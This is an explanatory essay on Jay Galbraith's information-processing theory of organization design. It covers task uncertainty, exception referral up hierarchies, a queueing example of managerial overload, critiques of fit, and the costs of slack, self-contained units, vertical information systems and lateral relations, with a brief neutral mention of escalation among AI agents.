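# Galbraith's information-processing view of organizations: uncertainty, exceptions and who handles them

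## Divided work, rules and exceptions

The information-processing view of organizations is a theory of why firms, agencies and project teams are structured as they are. Jay Galbraith, an American scholar of organization design, set it out in a 1973 book and a 1974 article. He saw an organization as a group of people who must share information to get a job done, and he argued that the less they know about the job beforehand, the more information they must exchange while doing it. Much of this information concerns exceptions, which are cases that a worker's rules, plan or targets do not cover, or that break them. Hierarchies usually deal with exceptions by upward referral, in which the worker passes the case one level up to a handler, someone with the authority to settle it. Galbraith argued that enough uncertainty overloads such a hierarchy, and he named four remedies.

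### Why divided work needs coordinating

The theory starts from a trade-off that James March and Herbert Simon described in *Organizations* (1958). Galbraith (1968), in *Achieving Integration Through Information Systems*, explained that an organization gains from specialization because people who do one narrow subtask do it better, but it then has to coordinate the subtasks so that they fit together. The work of coordination can grow faster than the number of units, since each new unit may need to deal with every existing one. Going from five units to ten, for example, raises the maximum number of pairs from 10 to 45.

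One of Galbraith's examples came from Rockart's study of medical clinics where patients see several specialists instead of one general practitioner. A typical clinic had five or six specialists in each of ten to twelve departments, plus three or four laboratories and X-ray facilities. Which doctor a patient should see next, and when, depends on what the first doctor finds and how long the examination takes. If an emergency calls one doctor away, schedules in other departments go wrong too. This is interdependence, meaning that what happens in one subtask affects what people can or should do in another.

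James Thompson, who taught Galbraith, distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967). Under pooled interdependence, units draw on common resources or contribute to a common result but have no direct dealings. Under sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input, as when Boeing's commercial aircraft passed from design through fabrication and assembly to testing. Under reciprocal interdependence, each unit depends on the other, as when fabricators find that they cannot make a part as drawn and the designers have to redraw it. Thompson paired each kind with a means of coordination: standard rules for pooled interdependence, plans and schedules for sequential, and mutual adjustment, which means talking during the work, for reciprocal.

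The number of subtasks in a job depends on the level at which one looks at it. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure and Its Use in Predicting Effects*, gives the example of a car maker. Designing a car is a subtask of producing cars, but it is also a goal with its own subtasks, such as designing the engine and the body. So the same person can be a worker to the level above and a manager to the level below, and an exception passed on from one level may be ordinary work at the next.

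Interdependence causes problems when the person who decides sees only part of the job. Galbraith described a machine-shop dispatcher, who picks the next job for a free machine. Because he knows only about his own department, he starts a long job and has to interrupt it an hour later for a rush order that was already in another department when he started. Had he known about the order, he could have run a 45-minute job first and avoided setting up the machine twice for the long one.

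### Bounded rationality and programs

No manager, however able, can see everything and direct every step of a large job. Simon's work explains why. He argued that people mean to choose well, but they can attend to only a few things at once, know only some of the options and consequences, and can calculate only so far. He called this bounded rationality. Someone who decides under these limits usually searches until an option looks good enough and then stops. The limits also mean that when people give attention to coordinating, they have less for everything else.

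March and Simon argued that organizations cope by using *programs*. A program is a set of actions that a signal triggers, with little or no new search or deliberation. Their example is the gong in a fire station. When it rings, each crew member does his part without being given an order. Programs can have many steps and can branch depending on conditions. They help people coordinate because each person can predict what the others will do without asking. March and Simon called this coordination by plan, and distinguished it from coordination by feedback, in which people send new information during the work. They expected organizations to rely more on plans when the situation is stable and more on feedback when it varies.

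A program covers the cases its author foresaw. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", had already given a well-known answer for how to handle the rest in *Shop Management* (1903). Under his "exception principle", an assistant first goes through condensed reports and marks departures from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager should read those instead of the full record of the shop's work, and keep the rest of the day for policy and for judging the people under him. Later writers called this management by exception.

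An important difference between Taylor's exceptions and Galbraith's is whether work has to wait for a decision. Taylor's manager learns of a deviation from a report after the fact, and work has continued in the meantime. Galbraith's typical exception is a case that a worker cannot finish until somebody decides. Taylor used exceptions to save the manager's attention, but this works only while they are few, because handling many of them uses up the attention they were meant to save.

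Taylor also belonged to a generation that, in Malone's summary, looked for universal principles of good organization, such as Henri Fayol's rule that each person should have exactly one boss. By the 1960s, contingency theorists had studied firms in different industries and concluded that there was no one best way to organize, because the right structure depended on technology and on how fast the surroundings changed. Malone places Galbraith between the contingency theorists and the school of Simon and March. That seems right, since the contingency theorists had found that structure varied with circumstances, and Simon's work on the limits of attention gave Galbraith a reason why it should.

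### Galbraith and his three texts

Galbraith (1939–2014) grew up in Cincinnati, where his father was a clerk at a General Motors plant and spent his days tracking down missing boxcars of parts. He studied chemical engineering, paid for the degree by working on a General Motors assembly line, and took a doctorate in business at Indiana University. There he attended Thompson's seminar while Thompson was writing *Organizations in Action*, and he later credited Thompson with turning his interest from computers to organizations.

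Galbraith joined MIT in 1966. The next summer the department needed someone to run a research project at Boeing in Seattle, and none of the senior faculty wanted to spend the summer across the country. Galbraith went and spent two months interviewing and advising people at different levels of the company's plants. Boeing was building airliners for a very competitive market and also working for the space program. He wrote up the case in *Environmental and technological determinants of organization design* (1968). Two years later, Galbraith and Lavin's *Information processing as a function of task predictability and interdependence* (1970) treated the amount of information people process as the dependent variable, driven by the predictability and interdependence of their tasks.

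Galbraith set out the theory in three later texts. *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973), which he wrote during a stay in Brussels, is the first full statement, at about 150 pages. In INSEAD Knowledge's *In Memory of Jay Galbraith, Organisation Design Trailblazer*, Phanish Puranam recalls that the preface warned that "the reader will find nothing new" and claimed only to synthesize things that people usually treated separately. The 1974 article, *Organization Design: An Information Processing View*, condenses the argument into nine pages, and its abstract names Simon's theory of cognitive limits as the guiding influence. *Organization design* (1977) is the long version, at 426 pages. It restates the model in its third chapter and also covers how organizations manage their environment and reward people.

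Galbraith's 1977 book is more careful than his 1973 book, but readers have mostly used the earlier one. Kamal, reviewing the 1977 book in 2009, thought it more systematic and refined, but counted 487 Google Scholar citations for it and 2,893 for the 1973 book. Galbraith left his professorship at Wharton at the end of the 1970s and worked as a consultant for most of the rest of his life. His evidence therefore comes largely from companies he advised, which makes it detailed but a poor test of the theory.

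### Task uncertainty

In 1968 Galbraith still used "uncertain" in roughly its everyday sense, to describe a task whose outcome is hard to predict. He wrote about how stable or predictable the basic tasks were, and cited measures other researchers had used as proxies, such as the number of new products or the rate of change in the market. He wrote that the Boeing organization designing and producing the new 747 had a more uncertain task than the one responsible for the established 707.

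The later definition is stricter. As Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, quote it from the 1977 book, uncertainty is the difference between the information a task requires and the information the organization already possesses. In symbols,

*task uncertainty = information required − information possessed.*

Uncertainty in this sense depends on both the task and the organization. In the clinics, for example, when a patient returns for treatment or arrives with a referral, the clinic already has a diagnosis and can book the right doctors in advance. When a new patient telephones, the clinic does not know which doctors the patient needs or for how long. The doctors and equipment are the same in both cases, but treating the new patient is the more uncertain task because the clinic has less of the information it needs and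 can learn the rest only during the examination, after the work has begun.

Galbraith argued that the amount of information an organization needs depends on three things, which Kamal lists as output diversity, division of labor and level of performance. Output diversity adds information because a clinic that treats everything has far more routes to plan than one that treats only knees. Division of labor adds information because more specialists mean more handovers, and each handover can go wrong in its own way.

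The level of performance an organization aims for also affects how much it needs to know, though less obviously. Patients at one of Rockart's clinics, in a rural area, came almost as if on vacation and put up with long waits, so there was always a queue to keep the doctors busy. Patients at a clinic in a large city had other uses for their time. To both keep its doctors busy and keep waits short, that clinic needed to know much more about who would be where and when. The two clinics used the same technology, but the city clinic's harder target left less room for wrong guesses.

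An organization therefore partly chooses its own uncertainty. It can narrow its range of products, specialize less or settle for a lower standard. Each choice reduces the information it needs, which shrinks the gap between that and the information it already has.

Daft and Lengel identified a weak point in the definition. It fits the game of twenty questions, where a player identifies an unknown object from yes-or-no answers and an experimenter can calculate how much each answer helps. The game works because its questions have answers. Many managerial problems instead involve what Daft and Lengel call equivocality, where people hold conflicting interpretations and do not agree on what to ask. In their terms, uncertainty is ignorance of a variable's value, while equivocality is ignorance of whether the variable exists. If more clerks than usual are quitting, a survey of their reasons may settle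 the matter. But no data can settle for certain whether to buy another company, so managers have to talk until they share a view of what the problem is.

Galbraith's definition of uncertainty covers two kinds of exception. In the first, a worker lacks a fact and needs whoever has it, who may well be a colleague at the next bench. In the second, the instructions conflict or the goal itself is in doubt, and there may be no fact to find. A superior may then know no more than the worker does, but has the authority to choose.

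It also largely leaves out motives. March and Simon, as quoted by Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), described organizations as systems of coordinated action among people whose "preferences, information, interests or knowledge differ". A gap in information covers only the differences in information and knowledge. Kamal similarly objects that Galbraith's 1977 book does not consider people who misunderstand the information they have or misuse it on purpose. A worker with something to hide may never refer an exception.

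### Crowds, temporary organizations and AI agents

Galbraith wrote about factories and aircraft programs, where workers had managers, colleagues and a telephone. Some newer ways of dividing work remove one or more of these, which makes it easier to see what each contributes.

Microtask crowd work is the most extreme case. A requester splits a job into tasks that take seconds or minutes, such as labeling an image or correcting a sentence, and posts them on an online marketplace where strangers do them for a small fee. The workers usually do not know one another and may never see the whole job.

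A workflow joins such pieces into a fixed sequence of subtasks with set inputs and outputs, which someone writes before the work begins. For example, one worker might mark faulty sentences, a second rewrite them and a third choose the best version. In March and Simon's terms, a workflow is a program with a different person at each step. These people often have nobody to ask when a case does not fit the program.

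Flash organizations, which Melissa Valentine, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2017, restore the missing structure by organizing online experts into temporary organizations with roles, teams and a hierarchy. Members can change that structure as they work.

In recursive delegation to AI, a software agent called the orchestrator splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines the results. Those agents may split their parts again. Agents are programs built on language models, and they can take actions such as searching files or running code. Writers on these systems usually call upward referral "escalation", and it can end with another agent or with a human.

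In each of these settings, a person or program will eventually be given a subtask that doesn't fit the instructions. That person or program can improvise, ask a peer, give up or refer the case to a higher-level handler. Referral takes the handler's time and delays the work, while improvising risks a local fix that causes problems in someone else's part. A fair test of whether such subtasks need a higher-level handler would compare these options on work of similar uncertainty, and would measure delays and the handler's time as well as errors.

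## Why uncertainty overloads a hierarchy

Galbraith wrote his 1974 article to explain why task uncertainty affects the form an organization takes. He begins with a large organization that has divided its work among specialists, each of whom depends on many others but can talk to only a few of them. He considers rules, the hierarchy and targets as ways of coordinating these specialists, and argues that each works only up to a certain level of uncertainty.

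### From rules to targets

Rules work like March and Simon's programs. For example, a stock clerk who reorders a part whenever fewer than fifty remain never has to ask the assembly workers whether they will need more. But rules, like programs, cover only the situations that someone foresaw.

When no rule covers a situation, the worker refers it upward. Galbraith specified that it should go to the level where someone can see all the units it affects. Suppose a lathe breaks down and an order will be late. If the delay affects only the machine shop, its foreman can decide what to do. If it also holds up assembly, the decision belongs to the first manager in charge of both departments. If a customer will have to wait too, it may belong to someone higher still who also runs sales. On this view, even an unusual case can stay in the unit where it arose if it affects no other unit and someone there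 knows what to do and has the authority to do it.

Rules and referral work well while most cases recur, because managers see only the rare ones. As uncertainty rises, more cases are new, and managers eventually receive more than they can settle. The organization can then reduce referrals by setting targets, which specify results and leave the choice of actions to the people doing the work. Suppose one group is designing an aircraft's wing while another designs the fuselage. Their manager can give the wing group a weight limit, a budget, a completion date and the points where the wing has to attach. Within those limits, the wing group can solve its problems however it likes without telling the fuselage group.

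Targets give groups more discretion, so many events that would have broken a rule no longer count as exceptions. An exception now arises when a group cannot meet its target. That exception still goes up the hierarchy, and the manager over the affected groups sets new targets.

Setting targets works only if the organization can calculate sensible ones before the work begins. Galbraith argued that new products, new markets and new technologies make the targets wrong. If the wing turns out much heavier than planned, the groups designing the fuselage, the landing gear and the engines may all need new targets, and each change may upset another. The exceptions that targets were supposed to prevent then return and overload the hierarchy again, and the organization needs one of Galbraith's four remedies.

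Galbraith had described the same problem in 1968 as the decay of schedules. A factory might collect the status of every job, calculate a schedule that takes all departments into account, and follow it for two weeks. But from the first day, absent workers, broken machines and rejected parts make the schedule's assumptions less and less true. He argued that schedules decay faster when tasks are more uncertain. In one medical clinic he discussed, a central staff of twenty booked patients using lists of every doctor's free time. Missed appointments and changed assignments upset the schedule, so doctors averaged fifteen idle minutes a day while patients waited thirty minutes per appointment.

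### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since Galbraith did not calculate when a hierarchy overloads. Forty workers each handle 10 cases a day, for a total of 400. Their manager works an 8-hour day and takes 30 minutes on average to settle an exception. If 2% of cases are exceptions, the manager gets 8 a day and spends 4 hours on them. If 5% are exceptions, the manager gets 20 and would need 10 hours.

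Delays become serious well before the manager runs out of hours. In the simplest model of a queue, exceptions arrive at random, one manager takes them in order, and some take much longer to settle than others. (Formally, the arrivals follow a Poisson process and the handling times an exponential distribution.) If the load is the share of the manager's day that exceptions take up, then as long as it is below 1,

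*mean time to a decision = handling time ÷ (1 − load).*

| Exception rate | Exceptions a day | Manager's hours needed | Load | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 4 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 3% | 12 | 6 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 3.6% | 14.4 | 7.2 | 90% | 5 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 125% | keeps growing |

The times are in working hours and include the 30 minutes the manager spends on the case. At 90% load, an exception therefore waits four and a half hours on average before the manager starts on it. Going from a 2% to a 3.6% exception rate adds only 80% more exceptions but makes the average decision take five times as long, because exceptions arrive unevenly. A manager with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the three cases that arrive at eleven, and a manager with little spare time takes a long time to catch up after a busy morning.

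At a 5% exception rate, the manager's backlog grows by four exceptions a day. After ten working days it contains 40 exceptions, or 20 hours of work. The rules still cover 95% of cases, so someone who looked only at the rules might think they were working well.

The delays depend on the example's assumptions. If every exception took exactly 30 minutes, the mean time to a decision at 90% load would be 2 hours 45 minutes instead of 5 hours, though it would still rise steeply near full load. The example also assumes that the manager has no other duties. If meetings and planning take half the day, a 2% exception rate is enough to fill the rest.

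The level above can become overloaded even sooner. Suppose a director runs ten such offices, each with a 2% exception rate, and a quarter of the exceptions affect more than one office. Each manager settles six exceptions a day, which takes three hours, and passes two up. The director therefore gets 20 a day, which take 10 hours at 30 minutes each. The managers have time to spare but cannot help, because none has authority over the other offices. So overload depends on how much units affect one another as well as on how uncertain their work is. Later models, such as the economist Luis Garicano's, treat the handler's time as a limited resource and are used to work out who should learn to solve which problems.

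### What has to go right for referral to work

The argument assumes that workers notice and report exceptions, and that the handler has the knowledge and time to settle them. Galbraith did not list these conditions; they come from tracing a single exception from the worker to the decision. The worked example tests only whether the handler has enough time.

An exception is easy to notice when it stops the work, as a missing tool does, but harder to notice when a rule seems to fit and doesn't. A clerk might apply the standard discount to a customer with a special contract and finish the case without referring it to anyone. The manager may learn of the mistake weeks later from a complaint. Greater uncertainty can therefore lead to more mistakes as well as more referrals, and a count of referrals will miss the mistakes.

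Research on hospitals gives good reason to doubt the assumption about reporting. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how nurses respond when something goes wrong in their work. According to Psych Safety's summary, they analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 process failures, of which 86% were problems such as missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information, and the rest were errors.

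Nurses mostly got what they needed and carried on, which the researchers called first-order problem solving. Second-order problem solving, which also addresses the cause, was rare. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, in the trade magazine PSQH, describes a 2001 report by Tucker and colleagues in which only 7% of nurses went beyond the quick fix, and they only told someone about the problem. There was only one instance of someone changing the system to make the problem less likely to recur. The researchers blamed a lack of time and a culture that valued quick, self-sufficient solutions, and suggested that people who reported small failures risked being seen as complainers.

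These nurses were doing their jobs well in one sense. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that they focused on getting each patient what that patient needed, and that "there's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures." Her examples included security tags that kept falling off infants and towels that ran short on three-day weekends. A nurse who finds a towel solves the immediate problem without referring it upward, and waiting for someone higher up would have been worse for the patient. But she cannot change how many towels the laundry sends, so the same exception will return at the next long weekend. There is much more reason to refer the recurring cause upward than the individual event. Edmondson (2004), in *Learning from failure in health care*, argued more generally that health care organizations rarely learn systematically from small failures.

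If the forty office workers with a 5% exception rate referred cases as rarely as those nurses reported problems, only 7% of their 20 daily exceptions would reach the manager. That is an average of 1.4 a day, or about 42 minutes of work. The manager would seem to have plenty of spare time while the workers improvised solutions to the other 18 or 19.

People also keep quiet because speaking up may harm them. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) wrote that employees often hesitate to give superiors information that might seem negative or threatening. One man in information systems raised a concern about some policies and was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He could not risk his job, so he became a "yes man". The Institute for Public Relations, in *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, noted that the study was qualitative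 and its findings needed testing on more employees. Morrison, See and Pan later ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of health care workers and one across many industries. According to NYU Stern's account of these studies, a key reason employees stay silent is that they feel powerless.

Workers may not report exceptions, which is a problem for Galbraith's argument because the exceptions a manager most needs to hear about are often bad news. A missed target may reflect badly on the worker who missed it or the manager who set it. Overload may make workers report even less, since those who wait five hours for each decision will probably start deciding for themselves. Referrals would then fall while exceptions kept rising.

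Even a manager who hears about every exception may not know how to settle it. Workers refer exceptions to someone who sees more of the organization but usually less of the work. The worker has to summarize what happened and may leave out a detail the manager needs. Kamal objected that Galbraith's 1977 book does not discuss the quality or relevance of the information that an organization processes. Even complete, accurate reports would not be enough to settle the equivocal cases that Daft and Lengel described.

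Disagreement between units makes this harder. In 1968 Galbraith distinguished the total uncertainty of an organization's task from differences in uncertainty between its units. He expected the total to determine how many decisions had to be made, and the differences to determine how hard it was for units to work together. For instance, engineers designing something new come to see the work differently from people in a more predictable manufacturing department. He set these differences aside in that paper, and the later overload argument also mostly concerns the number of decisions. The gap seems to have lasted, because Joseph and Gaba, in *Organizational Structure, Information Processing, and Decision Making*, still found little research on informational sources of conflict. A manager may need much more than 30 minutes to settle a dispute between two departments, and gets information about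 it from people with a stake in the outcome.

### Do capacity and requirements always match?

Galbraith also claimed that the information a task requires and the organization's capacity to process it always match. If an organization takes on a more uncertain task and does nothing else, deadlines slip, budgets overrun or quality drops. This lower performance reduces the information the task requires until the existing capacity is enough. Galbraith counted lower standards as a form of slack, so an organization that doesn't choose a remedy ends up with slack by default.

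The forty-worker office shows how this could happen. Suppose that 5% of cases are exceptions and that a worker who meets one cannot start a new case until the manager has settled it. The manager can settle at most 16 exceptions a day, the number that 320 cases produce. Output therefore falls from 400 cases a day to 320 at best, and on average at least eight workers are waiting at any time. The manager's capacity of 8 hours now matches the 8 hours that the exceptions require, but only because the office does a fifth less work.

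In symbols, let *R(p)* be the information processing needed to perform at level *p*, and let *C* be the organization's capacity. Galbraith's claim is that performance adjusts until

*R(p) = C.*

No observation seems able to contradict this claim. If a project finishes on time, its capacity was sufficient, and if it finishes late, its performance has fallen to match its capacity. A critic can fairly call this circular when poor performance is the only evidence of the lack of capacity that is supposed to explain it.

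The claim also applies only to a shortage of capacity, which can force performance down. Extra capacity does not necessarily raise it. If the office's exception rate fell to 1%, the manager would have six spare hours, but it does not follow that the workers would handle more cases or handle them better.

Daft and Lengel cite Galbraith together with Michael Tushman and David Nadler for the prevalent view that organizations are designed to process more data and so reduce uncertainty. In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design* (1978), Tushman and Nadler proposed that an organization is more effective when its capacity fits its requirements. Unlike Galbraith's account, theirs allows the two to differ. Too little capacity leads to poor decisions and poor coordination, while too much wastes time and money. In the notation above, they compare *C* with *R(p\*)*,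 where *p\** is the desired level of performance. The 5% office is in balance by Galbraith's account but a misfit by theirs, because 400 cases require 10 hours of the manager's time and only 8 are available.

Testing this requires separate measures of uncertainty, capacity and performance. Van de Ven and Drazin (1984), in *The Concept of Fit in Contingency Theory*, showed that researchers had often left one out. In what they call the selection approach, researchers assume that effective organizations have structures that fit their circumstances, and check only whether circumstances and structures go together. Many early researchers who took this approach presented no evidence on performance, so they could show that units with more exceptions had different structures, but not that those structures worked. In the interaction approach, researchers test whether the combination of circumstances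 and structure affects performance.

Galbraith's claim that the match is automatic resembles the selection approach, which also takes the match for granted. Tushman and Nadler's version needs the interaction approach. Later surveys that used the interaction approach gave mixed results, and *Structural Contingency Revisited* concludes that studies after the early successes did not consistently support contingency theory.

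Van de Ven and Drazin also pointed out that a unit does not always choose its own structure. Governments, industries and head offices impose uniform rules, so two departments with very different work may have the same reporting lines. A department might refer every exception upward because company policy requires it, even if its own staff could settle most of them. Their third approach, the systems approach, allows for several equally effective combinations of circumstances and structure. This fits the clinics Galbraith described in 1968, which he judged effective even though they used different information systems with identical technology. The systems approach also makes the theory harder to refute, because two very different organizations can both count as fitting unless the researcher says beforehand which combinations should fail.

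Before he made the matching claim, Galbraith had begun a study with some of the measures needed to test it. With Donald Marquis at MIT, he collected data on 32 research and development projects for NASA and the Department of Defense. The study recorded whether each project overran its cost and schedule, along with possible causes. These included whether the project used PERT, a method of planning a project as a network of dependent tasks, whether it had much subcontracting, and whether it used a functional or a project organization. Because the study recorded overruns separately from the design of the organization, it could have found that more detailed planning made no difference. Its weakness as a test of fit is that it did not measure how uncertain each project was. Galbraith assumed that all of them were highly uncertain because they used advanced technology.

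Performance can also fall for reasons that have little to do with information. Kamal remarked that information processing matters less if an organization lacks basic resources. A factory with no steel will miss its deadlines however quickly its managers settle exceptions. *A Summary and Review of Galbraith's Organizational Information Processing Theory* adds that the design problem depends on relations between people, departments and organizations as well as on task uncertainty. A convincing test would have to rule out such causes by studying organizations whose tasks became more uncertain while their staff, materials and procedures stayed the same. It would also measure any spare time they had at the start. If delays, costs and errors did not rise once that spare time was gone, that would be strong evidence against Galbraith's theory.

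### A fifth strategy

Galbraith also suggested in 1974 that his four remedies were exhaustive. This is partly true by definition. Slack includes lower standards, so any organization that uses none of the other three and lets performance fall has used slack. The categories are also broad enough to cover most other responses. Suppose the overloaded office hires a second manager. If each manager takes twenty workers, the office has arguably created two self-contained units. If the second manager works as the first one's assistant, the hire could count as an investment in the vertical information system.

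The list left out the option of changing the environment that produces the exceptions. Galbraith added this in his 1977 book, and it is often called his fifth strategy. Kamal lists three forms of it. Independent strategies are those an organization carries out alone, as when a seasonal business offers discounts in quiet months. Cooperative strategies involve arrangements with others, such as a long-term contract with a supplier. Strategic maneuvering involves moving to different surroundings, such as by leaving a market where demand is too unpredictable.

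The idea draws heavily on Thompson. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his propositions that organizations try to smooth their inputs and outputs, and to anticipate the changes they cannot smooth. When that fails, they ration. They also keep alternatives available so that no single supplier or customer gains too much power over them.

The 1974 article left this out, which is a little surprising because Galbraith had given examples of something close to it in 1968. One clinic sent new patients a long questionnaire about their symptoms so that it could make a diagnosis and book the right doctors before the visit. He noted that a clinic could also reduce uncertainty by accepting only patients referred by other doctors. These measures change the incoming work, which the four remedies mostly take as given.

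Acting on the environment can keep an exception from reaching the worker, so no one higher up has to handle it. But it often leaves someone else with the problem. If the clinic accepts only referred patients, a person with unexplained symptoms has to find another doctor, who takes on the uncertain task of making the first diagnosis.

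## The four remedies and what each costs

Each of Galbraith's four remedies helps match the information a task requires to the organization's capacity to process it. Slack lowers the level of performance *p*, which here includes cost and delivery time as well as quality. Self-contained units lower *R(p)*, the information that a given level of performance requires. Vertical information systems and lateral relations raise the capacity *C*. Kamal notes that the remedies are not mutually exclusive, so an organization can combine them.

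The examples below compare the costs of the four remedies in the overloaded office from the worked example, where the manager gets 20 exceptions a day and needs 10 hours to settle them but has only 8. They assume that each remedy cuts the 10 hours to 5, so the remedies differ mainly in who bears the cost and how large it is. Galbraith gave no figures of this kind, and other assumptions could easily rank the remedies differently.

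### Slack

Galbraith's example of slack is the job shop, a factory that makes small orders to customers' specifications and sends each one through its machines by a different route. Good schedules are hard to find because the number of possible schedules grows so quickly with the number of orders. Ten orders waiting for one machine can run in 3,628,800 different sequences. Galbraith observed that job shops quote delivery times long enough to keep the scheduling problem manageable. If a shop could finish an order in two weeks but has promised it in six, a lathe can break down without making the order late, and nobody has to decide whose order should go first. Competing shops have the same difficulty, so long delivery times become standard in the industry.

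Slack makes exceptions rarer and the remaining ones easier to settle. If the assembly department keeps three days' worth of parts on its shelves, a two-day breakdown in the machine shop does not affect it, and the shop's foreman can deal with the breakdown himself. Without the stock, the breakdown would have gone to the manager over both departments.

The designer has to choose what to relax and by how much. Later delivery dates make customers wait, and stock ties up capital. A larger budget costs money directly, and a looser weight limit gives the customer a worse aircraft. Greater uncertainty requires more of any kind of slack. Suppose the time a shop takes to finish an order is normally distributed with a mean of 10 days, and the shop wants to miss no more than 5% of its delivery dates. It has to quote the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, which is about 13 days if the standard deviation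 is 2 days and about 20 days if it is 6.

If half of the office's exceptions were cases about to miss their deadline, and workers could finish those cases with two more working days, longer deadlines would reduce the manager's load to 10 exceptions a day, or 5 hours of work. But people who have more time often use it. If every case took two days longer, 400 customers a day would wait longer, and the office would have 800 more unfinished cases at any time, while the manager would make ten fewer decisions a day. The office could take on fewer cases instead, but at a 5% exception rate it would have to turn away half of its work to halve the exceptions.

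### Self-contained units

Self-containment means grouping people by what they produce instead of by skill, so that each product, region or type of client has a unit with most of the resources it needs. When people are grouped by skill, all the engineers are in one department and all the salespeople in another, and each department works on every product.

Galbraith's example is a professional organization with three groups of clients, each of which creates enough work for about a third of a programmer. While the groups share one programmer, someone has to schedule his time and decide whose program comes first. If the organization splits into three units, none of them has enough programming to justify hiring a programmer, so the other professionals write their own programs. This removes the scheduling, but the organization loses its specialist. It may also need three computers instead of one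 large shared one.

Losing specialists can make the product worse as well as more expensive. In his 1968 paper, Galbraith cited research by Donald Marquis and David Straight, who found that research and development projects had better technical performance in functional organizations, where engineers belong to a department for their specialty, than in project organizations, where they belong to the project. *The Matrix Organization*, from the Project Management Institute, similarly says that pure project organizations soon proved unwieldy and made specialist functions less efficient.

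Designers choose what to base the units on and how many functions to put in each. A unit that contained every function would in effect be a separate organization. Galbraith imagined one company with eight of its fifteen functions in its product divisions and another with twelve. Functions tend to stay at the center if they benefit from scale, require rare skills or help top management keep control. In *The Structuring of Organizations*, Mintzberg describes a typical pattern in which the divisions make marketing and manufacturing decisions while headquarters keeps control of finance and acquisitions.

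Suppose the office also employs a programmer shared by three client groups, and half of the manager's 20 exceptions are disputes over the programmer's time. Splitting the office into three self-contained units would end these disputes and leave the manager with 5 hours of exceptions. The case workers would then do the programming themselves. If it took the programmer 8 hours a day and takes them twice as long, they would spend 16 hours a day on it. Hiring another case worker in the programmer's place would recover 8 of those hours, leaving a net loss of 8 person-hours a day.

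Units can also lose time when they stop sharing people with the same skills. Suppose the office hires a second manager and each manager takes half of the workers. Each manager gets 10 exceptions a day, and under the queueing assumptions of the worked example, the mean time to a decision is 1 hour 20 minutes. If both managers took exceptions from one common queue, the mean would be about 49 minutes. Separate units are slower because one manager may be idle while cases wait for the other. But a common queue works only if each manager knows enough to settle any exception.

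### Vertical information systems

An organization that wants to keep both its standards and its specialists can send more data up the hierarchy and help the people there use it. As a plan goes out of date, managers fix it one exception at a time, but Galbraith argued that after enough exceptions it is better to collect fresh data and make a new plan. The designer has to choose how often to replan, how formal to make the language of the reports, and who or what will make the decisions.

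Replanning takes clerks' and computers' time, but an aging plan produces more exceptions every day. Let *K* be the cost of making a new plan, *c* the cost of settling an exception, and *g* the number by which daily exceptions rise for each day the plan ages. If each plan lasts *T* days, the average daily cost of replanning and of the exceptions that aging causes is about

*K/T + cgT/2,*

and this is lowest when

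*T = √(2K/cg).*

If a new plan takes 16 hours to make, the number of daily exceptions rises by one each day, and each exception takes half an hour to handle, the organization should replan every 8 days. Planning and exceptions together then take an average of 4 hours a day. If the plan goes out of date four times as fast, the organization should replan every 4 days, and the average doubles to 8 hours a day. This calculation is not Galbraith's, but it fits his 1968 claim that more uncertain tasks need more current information.

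At the extreme, the organization updates its data continuously. Galbraith's example was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which recorded each booking as it happened, so every new reservation could reflect all the others. He thought this kind of system was ideal in terms of information, but very costly.

A more formal language makes reports easier to send and read because it conveys more with fewer symbols. Galbraith's example was accounting, where one figure for a cost overrun can replace a page of description. But a formal language leaves out whatever its categories do not cover. Mintzberg asks how a salesperson in Baghdad could explain the nature of his clients to a manager in Birmingham. The salesperson could easily report how much each client ordered, but not which clients he trusts.

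More frequent and more detailed reports can also overload the person who has to decide. Galbraith proposed adding assistants or computers, or dividing the decision between a person and a machine. In the division he described in 1968, the machine does the parts that follow a fixed procedure and the person does the parts that take judgment.

Without this kind of help, a faster channel may achieve little. Mintzberg repeats a newspaper story that Simon had used about the U.S. State Department, which exchanged about 15 million words a month with 278 diplomatic outposts. The department was buying a $3.5 million computer system that could take in 1,200 lines a minute, while its old teletypes handled 100 words a minute. Simon called this "a touching faith in more water as an antidote to drowning," since the officials who had to read the cables would not read any faster.

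If a good system shows the office manager the history of a case and everything it affects, and this cuts the time to settle an exception from 30 minutes to 15, the manager's load falls from 10 hours a day to 5. If the system needs a one-minute entry for each of the 400 daily cases, the workers spend 6 hours 40 minutes a day typing between them, and the office also has to pay for the system. But if the system only adds ten minutes of reading to each exception without making the decision any easier, the manager's load rises to 13 hours 20 minutes a day.

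### Lateral relations

Lateral relations let people from different departments settle an exception together instead of referring it to the manager above them. This moves the decision down to where the information is without breaking up the specialist departments. Galbraith, Downey and Kates (2002) say in *How Networks Undergird the Lateral Capability of an Organization* that perhaps the greatest reason for doing this is that managers are short of time. They say a senior manager may decide faster than a group of peers, but then has to spend time explaining the decision to the people who will carry it out.

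Galbraith described seven forms of lateral relations and expected organizations to move through them in turn as uncertainty grows. The simplest is *direct contact*. For example, a testing manager who finds a fault calls the assembly manager and arranges a change. This works only if people know whom to call, and Galbraith and colleagues note that many employees have never met their counterparts in other departments. BMW addressed this while redesigning one of its models by moving the product designers, purchasing negotiators, marketing managers and financial analysts into the prototype factory together. Xerox gave 17,000 repair technicians an internal website to share what they knew, and by the same account their suggestions saved the company $100 million a year.

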